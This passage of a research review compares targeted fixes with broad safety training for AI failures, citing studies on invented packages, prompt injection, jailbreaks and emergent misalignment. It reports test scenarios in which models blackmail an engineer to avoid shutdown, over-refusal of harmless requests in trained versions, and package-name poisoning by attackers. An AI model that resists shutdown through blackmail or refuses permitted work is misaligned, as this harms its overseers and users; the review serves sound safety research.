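Arbuzov and colleagues collected 28 published results to show that targeted fixes work. The fixes include running code to do arithmetic, retrieving documents, and checking answers before the user sees them. The table gives four examples.

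| Fix | Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Structured data in the wrong format | Over 60% | 0% |
| Running code for arithmetic | Calculation errors, as a share of failures on school mathematics problems | 30% | 0% |
| Retrieving legal sources | Invented citations | Over 30% | Under 0.2% |
| Web access for GPT-5 | Wrong answers to factual questions | 47% | 9.6% |

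In the arithmetic example, the fix eliminated all calculation errors, but these had caused only 30% of the failures. Almost all the remaining errors were faulty reasoning (62%) or misunderstood problems (36%).

Removing an error also doesn't guarantee a good output. In the data from Wen and colleagues, rule-based repairs reduced NameErrors from 22.7% of failures to 2.3% and almost eliminated SyntaxErrors, which had been 5.8%. Together these reductions cover about 26% of the failures, but the repairs made only 17.1% of the failing programs correct. The rest of the repaired programs apparently still failed for another reason.

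Some common failures have no good fix. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the fixes they collected address 13 of the 17 ErrorAtlas categories. The rest include cases in which the model misinterprets a request and a clarifying question doesn't help. Removing the five largest categories would cut failures by 54%. If no fix worked on misinterpreted requests, the second-largest category, removing the other four would cut failures by 42%.

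The 28 results are published successes, so a typical fix may do worse. Some measure only overall performance, such as the share of on-screen computer tasks that an agent completes, so they don't show that a particular kind of failure disappeared. Nearly all concern invalid or incorrect outputs, and only one, a 79.2% reduction in toxic text, clearly concerns harmful content.

### What targeting can miss

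A targeted fix requires someone to know about the failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. These failures could still become dangerous in more capable models. Broad training might reduce them before anyone identifies them.

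The targeted modes can also account for a smaller share of failures when people use the model differently. In Goel and colleagues' tests, removing 95% of the violations in the three worst hazards would cut total violations by 36% with ordinary prompts but only 27% with jailbreaks. Even without attackers, fixes for reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction would cover a smaller share of the failures that occur with contracts from several, as Arbuzov and colleagues note.

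Two problems described in earlier sections also reduce the benefit of targeted fixes. When a fix blocks one error, the model can make a different one instead, which lowers s. A rare but severe failure outside the top three can cause much of the harm, which lowers p.

These are reasons to want broad training, but they don't show that it works. It could have little effect on failures that are rare, severe or unlike anything in the training data.

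### Training a model not to invent packages

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used targeted training to reduce invented package names. They chose 20 programming prompts for which two DeepSeek-Coder models named both real and invented packages. Their method, adaptive unlearning, works as follows:

1. The model writes code for a prompt and lists the packages it needs.
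2. Software checks each name against a copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the other tokens' probabilities close to their original values.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewrites it in different words and the process continues.

The researchers then tested the models on 40 new prompts, two variants of each original. The table compares adaptive unlearning with three other training methods. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of invented names, negative preference optimization does so more cautiously, and partial model collapse trains a model on a selection of its own answers. The coding score is the average success rate on four sets of programming problems.

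| Training | Invented names, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Invented names, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| Negative preference optimization | 14.2% | 66.1% | 17.6% | 76.2% |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

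Adaptive unlearning reduced the rate of invented names by 88% in the 7B model and 78% in the 16B model, both below the 95% assumed earlier. At 88%, the targeted failure modes would have to cause at least 57% of the harm for targeted fixes to prevent more harm than a broad method that halves all of it.

The 16B model also lost about four points on coding, while gradient ascent left its coding score almost unchanged. For this model, a developer would have to choose between fewer invented names and better code.

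Spracklen and colleagues measured how far the training moved each model's token probabilities from their original values. In the 7B model, the change was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for general instructions, and 0.08 for ordinary code. The training was therefore less precise than the difference between packages and code suggests, though a change in probabilities doesn't necessarily make answers worse.

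Training on prompts varied through six rounds of rewriting reduced the rate of invented names on new prompts to 3.9%, compared with 12.7% after training on the original prompts alone. But the test prompts were variants of the training prompts, so the results don't show whether the improvement extends to unrelated programming tasks.

General progress has been less effective against invented packages, at least in the best models. None of the five models Churilov tested in 2026 had a lower rate than the best 2024 model, which invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned. Open models have improved much more, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the 2026 test.

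As with a list of real packages, an attacker can undermine this training by registering an invented name first, so that the model learns to recommend that name more often. Churilov calls this oracle poisoning. The risk affects few names so far. In Churilov's data, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months.

### Training on ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues tested whether training against specific harmful failures would still work in new tests. The ten failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output). AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods for small open models. Each method ran for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

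For each of ten failures, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks without reducing its general abilities. The researchers then tested the results on another benchmark that the agents had not seen. Models trained with the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten failures. Most of the gains also appeared in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

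The fixes generalised much less when the agents could use only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on the benchmark the agents used. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). For jailbreaks, three teams of agents each optimised a different benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on other tests.

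"Prompt injection" covers more than one failure mode, since a model can improve on one test of it and remain just as vulnerable to others. A developer who treats the category as one target may fix only the version in the test. The share attributed to the top three failure modes would then overstate how much harm the fix could remove.

### Side effects of a broader target

The main experiments can't show whether fixing one failure makes another worse, because each run measured only its own target. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in which the agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. This is closer to broad safety training, although the agents still worked from a fixed list. Over a week, they trained and tested hundreds of versions of GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

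The researchers rejected any version that became significantly worse on one of the ten behaviors or refused more harmless requests than the original model. The table compares two versions of GLM-4-32B. The percentages show how much of the gap between the untrained model's audit score and a perfect score each version closed. The averages cover all ten behaviors.

| Behavior | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring version, rejected for over-refusal |
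|---|---|---|
| Help with causing harm | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Sexual content | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Average of ten | 25.5% | 53.2% |

The accepted version improved on all ten behaviors, so reducing one kind of harm didn't require increasing another. But the gains were very uneven, and the smallest was for help with causing harm, which includes some of the most serious failures. This behavior also got worse more often than any other, in 135 of the 340 versions the researchers scored. An average across behaviors could therefore overstate how much severe harm the training prevents.

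These percentages come from audit scores, so they aren't the fraction b of failures that training removes, but they suggest it is optimistic to assume that broad training halves every failure. The version that closed about half of the gap on average did so partly by refusing harmless requests more often. Over-refusal was also a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. A small, well-chosen dataset can apparently achieve most of the gain on known failures. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose the data, and the comparison doesn't show how the two models behave outside those ten failures.

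### Narrow scenarios and general principles

The most direct comparison of narrow and broad training comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

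The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like those in the tests. They also tried a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations are quite different from the tests because the model has no goal of its own and takes no action.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | None | 22% |
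| Similar scenarios, ordinary good responses | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, responses that explain ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of similar scenarios but achieved the same result. It also produced the best score for misaligned behavior in a separate, broader assessment.

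The quality of the responses mattered as well as their breadth. Among the similar scenarios, responses that explained the model's reasons worked far better than responses that were merely correct. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the final step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. For the original tests, good explanations seem to have mattered at least as much as the variety of situations.

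Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. The two models also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Training on a test also makes the test less useful. If a model stops blackmailing but the underlying tendency remains, the developer loses a warning sign without solving the problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore think narrow training makes sense for a specific weakness, such as vulnerability to one jailbreak, but not for behavior that reflects a wider problem.

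### When narrow training changes everything else

Narrow training can also have broad, unintended effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

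This effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. A general correction that doesn't target any particular subject can thus remove up to about half of the misaligned answers.

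One explanation is that many kinds of harmful output share a cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity that was present before the narrow training. Suppressing the pattern during that training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to a model without the training produced it. If this is right, fixing the shared cause could prevent harm across many subjects, even though a count of harmful outputs by subject would show no concentration.

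A single cause probably doesn't explain every failure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ considerably in which behaviors they showed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment varied across questions. They tried changing the learning schedule but found no model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying much better aligned elsewhere.

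A narrow fix isn't necessarily dangerous. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the models showed almost no emergent misalignment. The content of the training data therefore matters more than its narrow focus. But their review of earlier work includes cases in which apparently harmless data, such as statements of aesthetic preferences, caused emergent misalignment. A developer who trains a model to fix one failure should therefore also test it on unrelated subjects.

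### Using both approaches

The evidence for targeted fixes comes mainly from invalid outputs, and the evidence for broad training comes mainly from harmful ones. Constrained decoding and package checks work well because a clear rule separates good outputs from bad. No such rule exists for blackmail and deception, which can take forms that nobody has listed. None of these experiments compares targeted fixes with broad safety training on the same model and the same mix of failures, so the values of s and b come from different settings.

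Developers can use both approaches. Software can enforce clear rules, such as requiring that a package exist, while training improves behavior that no rule defines. Developers can also combine broad and targeted training, and the broad training can affect what a model learns from narrow examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a developer's written principles before giving them examples of good behavior. Models that saw the same examples could adopt different values depending on the principles in the documents.

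Combining targeted fixes with broad safety training helps more when the two methods remove different failures. Suppose the top three modes cause 40% of the harm, targeted fixes remove 95% of that, and broad training halves the total. If broad training halves the harm from every mode equally, the two together cut total harm by 69%. If broad training eliminates the top three modes, the fixes add nothing and the cut stays at 50%. If broad training reduces only the other modes, the combined cut is 88%.

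Failure modes that were common in the original model may have become rare after broad training, in which case the remaining failures need different fixes. This is a reason to measure failure modes again after training, before deciding which ones to target.
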